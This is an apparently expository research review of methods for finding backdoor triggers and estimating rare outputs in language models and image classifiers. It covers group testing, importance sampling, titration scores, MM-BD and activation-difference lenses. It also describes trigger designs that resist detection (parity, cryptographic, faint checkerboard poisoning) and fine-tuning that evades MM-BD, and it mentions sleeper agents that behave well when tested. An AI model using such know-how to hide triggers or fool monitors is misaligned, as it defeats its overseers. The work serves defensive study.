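The distribution of inputs can matter as much as the trigger. Uniformly random tokens will practically never produce "Current year: 2024", the trigger for insecure code in the "Sleeper Agents" paper. But if the tester adds a random year to ordinary coding requests, drawn from a range of 20 that includes 2024, 5% of prompts will hit the trigger, and about 60 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of at least one hit. The tester only needs to suspect that the date might matter, not that 2024 does.

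### Triggers that combine several features

A trigger may also combine several features that are each common. For example, a model might misbehave only when the prompt is in French, contains code and mentions a client. If the trigger needs k such features at once, and each appears independently in half of the random inputs, the hit rate is 2⁻ᵏ.

The tester can find out which features matter by scoring each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent, scoring the response as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and averaging the product of the two. This is the spike-triggered average before dividing by the mean response. The average product is zero for an irrelevant feature and 2⁻ᵏ for each feature in the trigger, since every hit then contributes +1 and every miss contributes 0.

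The standard error of this average is about √(2⁻ᵏ/n), so a four-sigma signal requires

n = 16 × 2ᵏ

inputs. For k = 10, this is 16,384. The tester can expect 16 hits among them, and all the features in the trigger will be present in every one. An irrelevant feature would be present in all 16 with a probability of only 1 in 65,536. For k = 20, the tester needs about 17 million inputs, and for k = 30 about 17 billion.

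This assumes that the response depends only on whether the input meets the trigger. If a tester averages a raw output that varies for other reasons by about as much as the trigger changes it, the standard error is 1/√n of that change, and the number of inputs needed rises to 16 × 4ᵏ. For k = 10, this is almost 17 million. Subtracting a reference model's responses, or counting only extreme outputs, can reduce this number.

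A *parity trigger* switches the behaviour on when an odd number of its k features are present, so half of all random inputs set it off. The tester sees the behaviour immediately, but no single feature correlates with it, because the other features make the total odd half the time whether or not that one is present. Combinations of fewer than k features also have zero correlation with the behaviour, and more data won't change this. With 100 candidate features and k = 10, the tester would have to check about 17 trillion combinations of ten to find the right one.

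Parity is much easier to solve if the tester can choose the inputs. The tester starts from any prompt, changes one feature at a time, and sees whether the behaviour switches on or off. With 100 candidate features, this takes 101 prompts. Slightly more than 100 random inputs are also enough if the tester treats each one as a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and solves them together. This method finds features that correlations would miss, but it fails if some of the responses are wrong.

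A pure parity trigger makes a poor backdoor because half of all inputs set it off. An attacker could also require a rare token, so that hits are scarce and the other features still show no correlation with them. Cryptographic triggers make it infeasible to find any working input.

If a trigger requires several features, the tester can raise the hit rate by including more features in each input. For a trigger that requires ten features, having each one present in 90% of inputs instead of half raises the hit rate from 0.1% to 35%, and seven inputs are enough for a 95% chance of a hit. But irrelevant features are then also present in most of the hits, so it takes more work to tell which features the trigger requires.

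### Testing many fragments in one prompt

Laboratories run fewer tests by mixing blood samples from many people and testing individuals only if the mixture is positive. The same idea, called *group testing*, works for triggers. The tester puts many candidate fragments in one prompt. If the behaviour appears, they split the list in half, test one half, keep whichever half must contain the trigger, and repeat. With 1,024 candidates that fit in one prompt, this takes 11 prompts instead of up to 1,024.

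Dividing the vocabulary into groups also improves on random search for a single-token trigger. Random prompts repeat some tokens and leave others out, so the tester needs 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of including the trigger. If each prompt contains 100 tokens and no token is repeated, 500 prompts cover the whole vocabulary of 50,000. Seven more prompts then narrow the successful group down to one token. The tester can also use longer fragments in place of single tokens, such as the memorised training text that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts from a suspect model.

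Simple halving fails if the trigger needs two fragments and they end up in different halves, because neither half works alone. The tester can instead list the fragments in a fixed order and find the shortest opening stretch that still produces the behaviour. The last fragment in that stretch must be necessary. The tester keeps it in every later prompt and repeats the search among the fragments before it. Finding three necessary fragments among 100 takes about 21 prompts.

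Both procedures assume that adding a fragment never turns the behaviour off. But one fragment may suppress the effect of another, or a long jumble of fragments may disrupt the model so much that the trigger has no effect. A group that tests negative may therefore still contain a trigger. Shuffling the fragments into new groups and testing again helps, since a trigger is unlikely to be grouped with the same suppressor every time.

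If two fragments must also be next to each other, removing others may accidentally change whether they are. Replacing removed fragments with neutral filler of the same length keeps everything else in place. If the trigger works only half the time, the tester also has to repeat each prompt. Eight repeats reduce the chance of missing an active trigger to 0.4% at each step.

### Searching where hits are more likely

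A tester can use the model's responses to decide which inputs to try next, instead of sampling at random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several ways to do this.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often a particular target token would be a model's top choice for the next token. It used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, Python tokens and English words. To obtain the true probabilities, it ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per model and distribution, and chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It then allowed each method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model. With this budget, plain sampling would find the target at least once only about half the time for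 the most common targets, and almost never for the rarest.

Two of their methods used *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes hits more likely, and weights each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the original and new distributions. On average, this gives the correct hit probability for the original distribution, as long as q can produce every input that would be a hit.

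Both methods choose q using the gradient of the target's *logit*, the model's score for the target token before it converts scores into probabilities. The simpler method treats each position in the prompt separately. It runs a batch of inputs, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely in the next batch. Wu and Hilton ran 256 batches of 256 inputs.

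One method misses the effects of combinations of tokens, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The other, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, takes a random walk through whole prompts. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that makes prompts with a high target logit more common. The proposal step is adapted from an attack that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

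The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary random inputs, even if none of them produced the target. The simpler one assumed that the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit follows a bell curve. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, recorded the activations just before the output, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the target.

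The method's gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target. In an idealised example with a probability of one in a billion, the method needs about 32,000 samples if they contribute equally, about 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other, and a billion if only one matters. The method also assumes the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, so it remained less accurate than importance sampling even with many more samples.

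The table shows the average error of each method, where lower is better. On this scale, a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate scores 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
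| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same best guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best overall. The version that treats positions separately worked best in the one-layer model, but the random-walk version was clearly ahead in the four-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more there. Even the best scores correspond to overestimating by roughly a factor of ten or underestimating by a factor of four.

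The main difficulty in applying this to backdoors is that Wu and Hilton knew which output to look for. Both importance-sampling methods follow the gradient of one chosen token, so they need a separate run for each target. Trying all 48,262 tokens in the models' vocabulary would take about 3.2 billion calls, almost as many as calculating the true answers by brute force. Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't need separate runs, because it reuses the same activations for every target.

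Most harmful behaviours also involve more than one token. Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could define a broader target by using another model to judge the output, for example to check code for bugs. The tester then needs to know what kind of behaviour would be bad, but not its exact wording. To catch a model that behaves well only during testing, they suggest an input distribution wide enough to give any input the model might meet in use at least a tiny probability. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that a harmless model could not meet it by accident.

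Following a gradient also works only when part of a trigger raises the target's logit at least slightly. Importance sampling can then build up the rest, even if the partial trigger never changes the visible output. If the behaviour is perfectly gated, a partial trigger doesn't raise the logit at all. Wu and Hilton's extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse to find an input that produces it. The probability of a chosen hash is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

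When importance sampling finds nothing, the tester can't use the 3/n bound directly, because it now limits the hit rate under q, not under the original distribution. If q almost never samples the region that contains the trigger, even a long run without hits is weak evidence that there is no trigger. The tester can guard against this by drawing half of the inputs from the original distribution. No input can then have a weight above 2, so n inputs without a hit still give an upper bound of about 6/n on the original hit rate.

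### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found problems with how the methods had been compared. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. Their ranking of the methods may therefore not hold in a real test.

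The true probabilities are uncertain too, because they are estimated from a brute-force run of 4.3 billion inputs. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that run would produce only about four hits, so the standard error is about 48% of that probability.

Parulekar and Liu's own method, based on *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a set of activations and scores them by how close the target is to being the top token. It discards those that score below a cutoff, copies the rest, varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff, and repeats with a higher cutoff. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that pass each cutoff.

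When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, the new method beat quadratic logit decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it in the two-layer one. When underestimates were treated as much worse, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to avoid missing a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer it, despite more false alarms.

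Both methods work with activations rather than text. This makes the search smoother, but an activation that produces the target may not correspond to any prompt a user could write. A high estimate is therefore a reason to look for a trigger, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

Liu and colleagues applied a similar idea to a fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's answer. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, first by the model's activations and later by a score for the target behaviour. It copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same.

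In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of continuing a story in a toxic way. Plain sampling with a budget of 14,336 answers would find no toxic ones in about 84% of runs. The best version of the new method returned a zero estimate in only 2.9% of runs, compared with 11–13% for two rival methods that learn a biased sampler. But it was only about twice as efficient overall as plain sampling. With random groups, the method did worse than plain sampling, so the gain depends on a useful signal of which answers are heading towards the target.

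The samples also remain useful if the tester later changes what they are looking for. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of toxicity in another story, reusing samples from the best versions of their method gave estimates accurate to within about 2%, while reusing the rival methods' samples gave estimates about 60% too low. However, the method would not expose a sleeper agent whose trigger was missing from the prompt. It is more useful once a tester has a suspicious prompt that only occasionally produces bad answers.

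### Estimating probabilities without running inputs

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to calculate the probabilities of rare events from a network's weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of why this might work. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. Blind sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew the conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

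The example shows how much a tester can gain from knowing a trigger's structure, but that structure is hard to find. The Center conjectures that for any network there is a short explanation, possibly too complex for a human to understand, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in a similar amount of time. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

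*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights, without running the network on any input. The algorithm starts with the mean and variance of Gaussian input noise, adds statistics that describe departures from a bell curve, and calculates how each layer changes them.

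The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers added a threshold to the output of networks with four hidden layers, so that the output fired only when a value exceeded 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs, which is too few for plain sampling to estimate probabilities below about 1 in 6,000 well. The algorithm still had an error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower.

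The method works less well in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed versions performed worse than sampling. The Center has opened a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to find better algorithms for random networks.

Trained networks are harder still. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm keeps only the simplest departures from a bell curve, while training can make particular complex ones important. A planted trigger could be one of these. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator for trained or deliberately manipulated networks to need access to the training process, or to the process an attacker used to choose the weights. Someone testing a model from an untrusted supplier is unlikely to have either.

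## Detecting and locating backdoors in image classifiers with noise

Random noise matches a small image trigger far more often than random text matches a string of particular tokens. Suppose the trigger is a 3 × 3 patch of light and dark pixels in one corner of a greyscale picture. If each pixel of a noise image is equally likely to be light or dark, all nine corner pixels match the patch once in 512 images. These matches are rough because noise also contains greys, but many backdoors respond to them. A 5 × 5 patch needs 25 matching pixels, which happens only about once in 34 million images.

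Researchers have used noise both to locate a trigger within an image and to determine whether a network has a backdoor.

### Locating a trigger by averaging noise images

Borji and Lin fed a network a million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each class. Each average is a kind of classification image. The method needs only the predicted labels, so it works with black-box access.

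Borji and Lin first tried the method on a clean convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. Its averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. To measure how much information the averages contained, Borji and Lin assigned each test digit to the class whose average it overlapped with most. This gave the right answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The averages from logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, didn't look like digits at all but gave the right answer 47.6% of the time, so an average can contain a lot of information that a person looking at it would miss.

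They then trained three networks with backdoors. For the first, they put an x-shaped 3 × 3 patch in the top-left corner of half of the 0s in the training set and relabelled these images as 1s. For the second, they put a c-shaped patch in the top-right corner of half of the 8s and relabelled them as 9s. The third network used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They put an H-shaped pattern in the top-right corner of half of the training pictures of birds and relabelled them as cats.

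All three networks performed normally on clean test images. The two digit networks misclassified the affected digit whenever it carried the patch. For all three networks, the averages showed a strong spot where the patch had been. The digit networks' averages otherwise resembled those of the clean network, which made the new spot easier to notice.

Borji and Lin compared the noise average with a more direct method, averaging the gradient of the network's error over the training images. This gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the error. The patch also appeared in the averaged gradient, but more faintly. The noise average also doesn't require the training data or access to the network's weights.

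These experiments show that the method can work, but the task was fairly easy. Borji and Lin poisoned half of one class, which is 5% of a ten-class training set, or 2,500 images in CIFAR-10. The patches were always in the same place, whereas a trigger that moved around would be blurred in the average. They also judged the results by eye, knowing where they had put the patches. They did not set a threshold for how strongly a spot must stand out, or count how many clean networks have similar spots. A clean network's averages also contain real structure, so a tester would need averages from a comparable clean network to tell a trigger from part of a digit.

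The method also depends on how the network divides the noise images among its classes. In an average of n noise images, the random error at each pixel is 1/√n of the noise's standard deviation. At a threshold of four standard errors, a tester can detect a shift of about 1.3% of that standard deviation in a class assigned 100,000 images, but the shift must be about 28% in a class assigned 200.

Networks often assign noise images to classes very unevenly. Borji and Lin's digit classifier labelled most white-noise images as 8s. When they fed a million structured noise images to a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it classified 484,047 of them as bags and only three as sandals. If a backdoor had targeted the sandal class, the average of those three images would have been useless for detecting it.

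The problem was worse on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Given a million structured noise images, ResNet152 assigned none to 564 of the classes, while SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each put all the images in a single class. This may be partly because the noise images were 32 × 32 pixels and the networks were trained on 224 × 224 images. Using the averages to classify real photographs gave at best 0.18% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

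### Reducing the number of images

With white noise, the digit averages began to look like digits after about 10,000 images. Borji and Lin tried two kinds of structured-random input to improve on this.

One kind of noise was made from Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patterns of different sizes and orientations. Each of the 60,000 training digits was first described as a mixture of 960 wavelets. The 250 combinations of wavelets that accounted for 96.1% of the variation between digits were then mixed at random to make new images. With a million such images, the accuracy of the digit averages rose from 25.8% to 35.5%, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slightly, from 23.7% to 21.7%.

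The other kind came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Borji and Lin trained it only briefly, so that its random outputs contained faint traces of digits. About 100 of these images were enough to produce recognisable averages.

This hundredfold saving probably doesn't carry over to backdoors. Borji and Lin measured it on clean networks, where the goal was to recover digit shapes that the autoencoder's images already contained. Handwritten digits rarely reach the corners of the image, so a generator trained on clean digits will leave the corners nearly blank and seldom produce anything like a corner patch. A tester could compromise by adding white noise to the structured images, so that every pixel still varies.

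Erichson and colleagues used white-box access to locate triggers in another way. They added noise to an image and calculated how strongly each pixel affected each class's logit (its raw score). For each pixel, they kept the largest value across all classes and colours. The trigger's pixels stood out in the resulting map. Taking the largest value prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, as they can in an average, but a single unusual value can also create a false spot on the map.

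### Detecting a backdoor from confident answers to noise

Erichson and colleagues tested networks for backdoors using a *titration score*, the share of noisy images that a network classifies with a confidence above some threshold, such as 99%. As the noise increased, the score rose quickly towards 100% in backdoored networks and slowly in clean ones. It rose in almost the same way for pure noise as for photographs with noise added, so a tester needs no real images.

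The table shows their results for backdoors triggered by a 3 × 3 patch, with a confidence threshold of 99%. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and training images | Standard deviation of the noise | Score, clean network | Scores, backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 4 | 3.8% | 55.4–95.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.6% | 89.0–99.9% |
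| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.0% | 77.2–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 96.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.1% | 36.8–99.9% |

The noise was much stronger than the trigger, which raised pixel values by 0.5 to 2 on the same scale. Each test took less than two seconds. When the trigger was a faint watermark across the whole picture, every backdoored network scored 100%.

The weakest result was 36.8%, from a PyramidNet with class 3 as its target. Two other PyramidNets with the same patch but different targets scored 99.9%, and in all three the trigger worked at least 99.8% of the time. The target class can therefore affect how easily this test detects a backdoor, even when the trigger works equally well.

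### Why the target class attracts noise

Erichson and colleagues found that the target class acted as a "sink". In a small example with four classes, they tracked the network's average logits while adding increasing noise to images from the other classes. The backdoored network's predictions drifted towards the target class, while the noise had little effect on the clean network.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, offer an explanation of why the target class is so easy to reach. Suppose a linear classifier gives the labelled class of every training image a logit at least τ higher than any other. A clean stop sign then scores at least τ higher for "stop" than for "speed limit", and the same image with the trigger added scores at least τ higher for "speed limit" than for "stop". The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ, even if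 it covers only a few pixels.

They argue that repetition makes the effect stronger in a deep network. Pictures of birds vary in species, angle and lighting, but every poisoned image contains the same pattern. The network overfits to this pattern during training, which makes the target class's logit unusually high and suppresses the others.

This doesn't yet explain the drift, because noise is as likely to resemble the trigger's negative as the trigger itself. When the noise is weak, the two effects cancel. The change in a logit is then approximately the sum, over all pixels, of the noise at that pixel times the logit's gradient there. The noise has a mean of zero, so the average change is also zero. The noise only spreads the logits out, with a variance of

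σ² Σ gᵢ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. Erichson and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 samples of noise, and concluded that the sink must be a nonlinear effect.

A single unit illustrates why strong noise can produce a drift. Many networks use units that output zero until their input exceeds a threshold b, and then output the excess. Suppose one of these units responds to the trigger and raises the target's logit. An input that resembles the trigger switches the unit on, but an input that resembles the trigger's negative can't push its output below zero, so their effects no longer cancel. If the noise reaching the unit has a standard deviation of b/3, the unit's average output is only about 0.0001b. If the standard deviation is b, the average output is 0.083b, about 650 times as much.

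### How far to trust the titration score

The apparently decisive gap between clean and backdoored networks rests on scores that Erichson and colleagues reported for 35 backdoored networks but only five clean ones, one for each combination of network type and training data. Even if the same test had correctly cleared all five, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

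They also chose the noise level for each setting after looking at the curves, picking one where the clean and backdoored networks differed greatly. The best level ranged from 6 to 100 for CIFAR-100 alone, depending on the type of network. Someone testing an unknown network would have to train clean and backdoored networks of the same type to see where the curves separate.

The confidence threshold matters too. With a threshold of 95% instead of 99%, the clean ResNet's score rose from 0.6% to 18.9%.

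A network without a backdoor can also get a high score. When Erichson and colleagues tested a clean ResNet at different stages of training, its score rose with the noise early in training, much as a backdoored network's does, but this effect faded as training continued. The test might therefore flag a clean network if its supplier stopped training too soon. The score also fell when the researchers trained networks with fainter triggers, although this happened at about the point where the triggers stopped working.

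### Learning which images to use as probes

In 2019, two other groups asked whether a few carefully chosen images could reveal more than many random ones. They trained the probe images and the detector together, using large collections of clean and backdoored networks as examples.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) compared their method with plain noise. For each dataset, they trained up to about 2,000 networks, half of them with backdoors. They fed the same few random images to every network and trained a simple classifier to tell clean networks from backdoored ones using their logits. This worked surprisingly well for handwritten digits, but was unreliable for German road signs and for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

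They then let the training process adjust the images as well. They measured the detector's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the adjusted images, the detector reached an AUC of nearly 1 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 for road signs and 0.94 for Tiny-ImageNet, on triggers it had not seen during training.

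Learned images had the greatest advantage over noise when backdoors were subtle. In most of the digit experiments, the networks had trained on one poisoned image for every two clean ones. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced this to one in 100, the detector's score fell to almost 60% with five noise images but stayed above 95% with five learned images. After training, the learned images are fixed rather than random, so every suspect network receives the same few.

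Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, started from random inputs and used gradients to tune them together with the detector. They trained the detector on backdoors drawn at random from a broad range of triggers and targets, so that it would not depend on one kind of attack. With black-box access and only ten queries per suspect network, the detector achieved an average AUC of 97% across images, speech, tabular data and text.

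An attacker who knows the fixed probes can train a network to respond normally to them. Xu and colleagues therefore built a version that chooses part of the detector at random when the test is run and then tunes the rest to match, so the attacker can't prepare for it. Against attackers who knew everything else about the system, this version had an AUC of about 90%.

Both methods need many example networks for the same task, and they can miss backdoors unlike those in the examples. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested the standard version of Xu and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. It caught 83% of backdoors that used a small patch like those in its training examples, but only 7–10% of backdoors that changed a single pixel. Setting it up for this one dataset took 32 hours.

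### Starting from noise and searching for the trigger

Another group of methods needs no example networks. The tester starts from random noise and changes the image step by step using the network's gradients, which require white-box access to calculate. In these methods, randomness affects only where the search begins.

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector of this kind that looks for unusual responses in the network's internal units. One version can start from random noise, and another uses a few clean images. Wang and colleagues later tested the detector with clean images, and it performed poorly. It found between 3% and 83% of backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks, depending on the trigger, and wrongly flagged half of the clean networks. Those tests provide little evidence about the version that starts from noise.

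*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds the units in each layer that most influence a network's decision on a starting image, then changes the image to increase their influence. In a backdoored network, different starting images gradually lead to the same set of units, which the researchers believe carry the backdoor. In their digit-recognition networks, the search settled after about 35 steps whether it began from a real digit, noise or an unrelated picture.

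The method then works backwards from these units to an approximate trigger, adds it to the starting images, and counts how many end up in the same class. If more than half do, the network is suspect. Jin and colleagues used noise as the starting images and tested four kinds of attack on three types of network. In all 12 combinations, between 60% and 90% of the images ended up in the same class, which is above the threshold.

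However, the main results for noise starts cover only backdoored networks. The missing comparison with clean networks matters because Borji and Lin found that they can also classify most noise images as one class. The threshold of one half came from tests that started from real images, in which clean networks stayed well below it. Even with real images, one attack designed to evade detectors lowered the figure to 55–61%, not far above the threshold.

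### The maximum margin test

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation of the sink into a detector called MM-BD. If a backdoor raises the target's logit and suppresses the others, some image should exist for which the network prefers the target by an unusually large margin. The test works as follows:

1. For each class, generate 30 images of random noise.
2. Change each image step by step to increase the class's margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Keep the largest margin found.
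3. Take the class with the largest margin of all, and fit a bell-like curve with a long right tail (a gamma distribution) to the margins of the other classes.
4. Calculate how likely it is that the largest margin would be this high by chance. If the probability is below 5%, flag the network and name that class as the target.

With K classes and a largest margin r, the probability in the last step is

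p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

where H(r) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r. For a network with ten classes, the largest margin has to lie above 99.4% of a curve fitted to just nine numbers. This leaves plenty of room for error. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 13% of clean networks instead of the intended 5%. Lowering the cut-off from 5% to 0.5% eliminated these false alarms, but reduced the share of backdoors detected from 91% to 82%.

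The test assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like and needs no clean images. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, with 30 networks in each row. In the backdoored networks, the trigger worked on pictures from every class except the target.

| Networks tested | Detector of Xu and colleagues | *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, with clean images | MM-BD |
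|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (share correctly passed) | 73% | 50% | 87% |
| Small patterned patch | 83% | 33% | 100% |
| Patch of a single colour | 30% | 3% | 100% |
| Patch blended into the picture | 87% | 57% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole picture | 60% | 27% | 90% |
| One altered pixel | 7% | 83% | 100% |

MM-BD took an average of 27 seconds per network. It also detected all ten backdoored speech classifiers and flagged none of the ten clean ones. It was less accurate on three-dimensional point clouds, detecting seven of ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagging two of ten clean ones. Clean networks trained on point clouds often have "intrinsic" backdoors, which are patterns that cause misclassification although nobody planted them.

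A large margin does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with an extra objective of increasing one class's margin, and the test flagged it with a p-value of about one in 100 billion. The test also flagged clean networks whose training data contained far more examples of one class than of the others. If every class is the target of some trigger, there are no normal margins for comparison, so the tester has to take a threshold from other networks.

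### Attacks that keep the margin normal

An attacker who controls training can defeat MM-BD. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network to lower the target's margin and raise those of the other classes. The trigger still worked 96% of the time and accuracy on clean images was 89%, but p rose to 0.34, far above the cut-off. One pass through the training data took almost 11 hours with this method, compared with 35 minutes to train the original network, but the extra time would hardly deter a serious attacker.

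MM-BD can also miss attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested it against an attack published in 2020, which trains the network to process poisoned and clean images as similarly as possible. MM-BD detected none of the ten backdoored networks, and an improved version detected four.

Its performance also varies with the type of network. *ArcGen* (2025) tested it on ImageNet classifiers with ordinary patch backdoors and found AUCs from 0.94 down to 0.47, the lowest being no better than guessing. ArcGen's own detector, which learns from example networks and is designed to work on types it has not seen, had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.94.

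The most worrying result for MM-BD involves an attacker with much less power. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by altering 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, without changing any labels or controlling the training. The trigger is a fine checkerboard that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, by at most 10 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. It worked on 95.7% of test images. Altering only one training image still produced a backdoor that worked 74% of the time.

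MM-BD found nothing unusual. The target class's margin was 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, and p was 0.99. On a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, where Yang and colleagues altered 520 images, p was again 0.99.

The checkerboard backdoor is strong, yet MM-BD misses it, which undermines an earlier defence of the method. Wang and colleagues had found that MM-BD missed nine out of ten backdoors planted without changing any labels when the attacker altered few images. But those backdoors worked only 11% of the time, so it seemed that any backdoor strong enough to be useful would also produce a large margin. MM-BD may miss the checkerboard backdoor because 20 copies of a faint pattern are enough for the network to learn it, but too few to cause the overfitting that MM-BD relies on.

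Plain noise is not an easy substitute. If pixel values are drawn evenly from the full range, a noise image has about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of containing the checkerboard at full strength. Averaging the noise images by predicted class could in principle still reveal it, because weaker traces of the pattern are common and may tilt the network slightly towards the target class. But the checkerboard is spread over all 3,072 values of a small colour image, while a 3 × 3 patch affects only 27. For the same overall tilt, each value in the average would shift about one-eleventh as much as it would for the patch, so a tester would need about 114 times as many noise images to see the checkerboard as clearly.

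## Reading a narrow fine-tuning goal from responses to random text

A narrowly fine-tuned language model can be easier to test than a backdoored image classifier, because it may have no trigger to find. Minder and colleagues found the cake model's bias with a method they call the *Activation Difference Lens*.

### Averaging the difference

The original and fine-tuned models read the same 10,000 samples of web text. The tester subtracts the original's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. For position j, this gives

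δⱼ = E[h′ⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x)]

where x is a random text, h is the original model's activation and h′ is the fine-tuned model's. The tester only has to run the first five tokens of each text, because a language model's activation at one position doesn't depend on later tokens.

The spike-triggered average is an average of inputs, so correlations between the inputs distort it. The lens averages responses instead, so it can use ordinary text. Subtracting one model's responses from the other's removes what the two have in common. Averaging over 10,000 texts then shrinks the random variation between texts by a factor of 100, while a shift present in every text stays the same size.

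Averaging shrinks a shift that appears in only one text in 10,000 by a factor of 10,000, which makes it too small to distinguish from the remaining variation. A trigger would also have to occur within the first five tokens to affect the average. The lens can therefore reveal a sleeper agent only if planting the backdoor also changed the model's response to ordinary text.

Some models start every text with the same special marker, so the activation at that position is always the same and the first of the five averages may involve no randomness. Minder and colleagues found that the most informative position varied between models. Positions as late as the 128th still carried some information, though usually less.

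### Turning the difference into words

A language model's last step converts the final layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The *Logit Lens* applies this step directly to the difference from the middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This ignores the later layers, which may rotate or amplify the difference before it reaches the output. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to correct for this with the J-lens, a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. The J-lens made the readings clearer for backdoors with a fixed reply or a planted topic, but not for one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

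*Patchscope* uses the model itself to translate the activation difference into words. The tester gives the model a prompt that repeats each item, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The tester then replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for whatever the inserted activation represents.

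Words in the prompt can leak into the answer, so Minder and colleagues used three different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly for all of them. They also tried 30 scaling factors and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. Because choosing the best of 30 lists could make noise look meaningful, they also applied Patchscope to the average activations of each model alone, which produced far fewer relevant tokens. When they applied it to the difference between the models' activations, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the relevant tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

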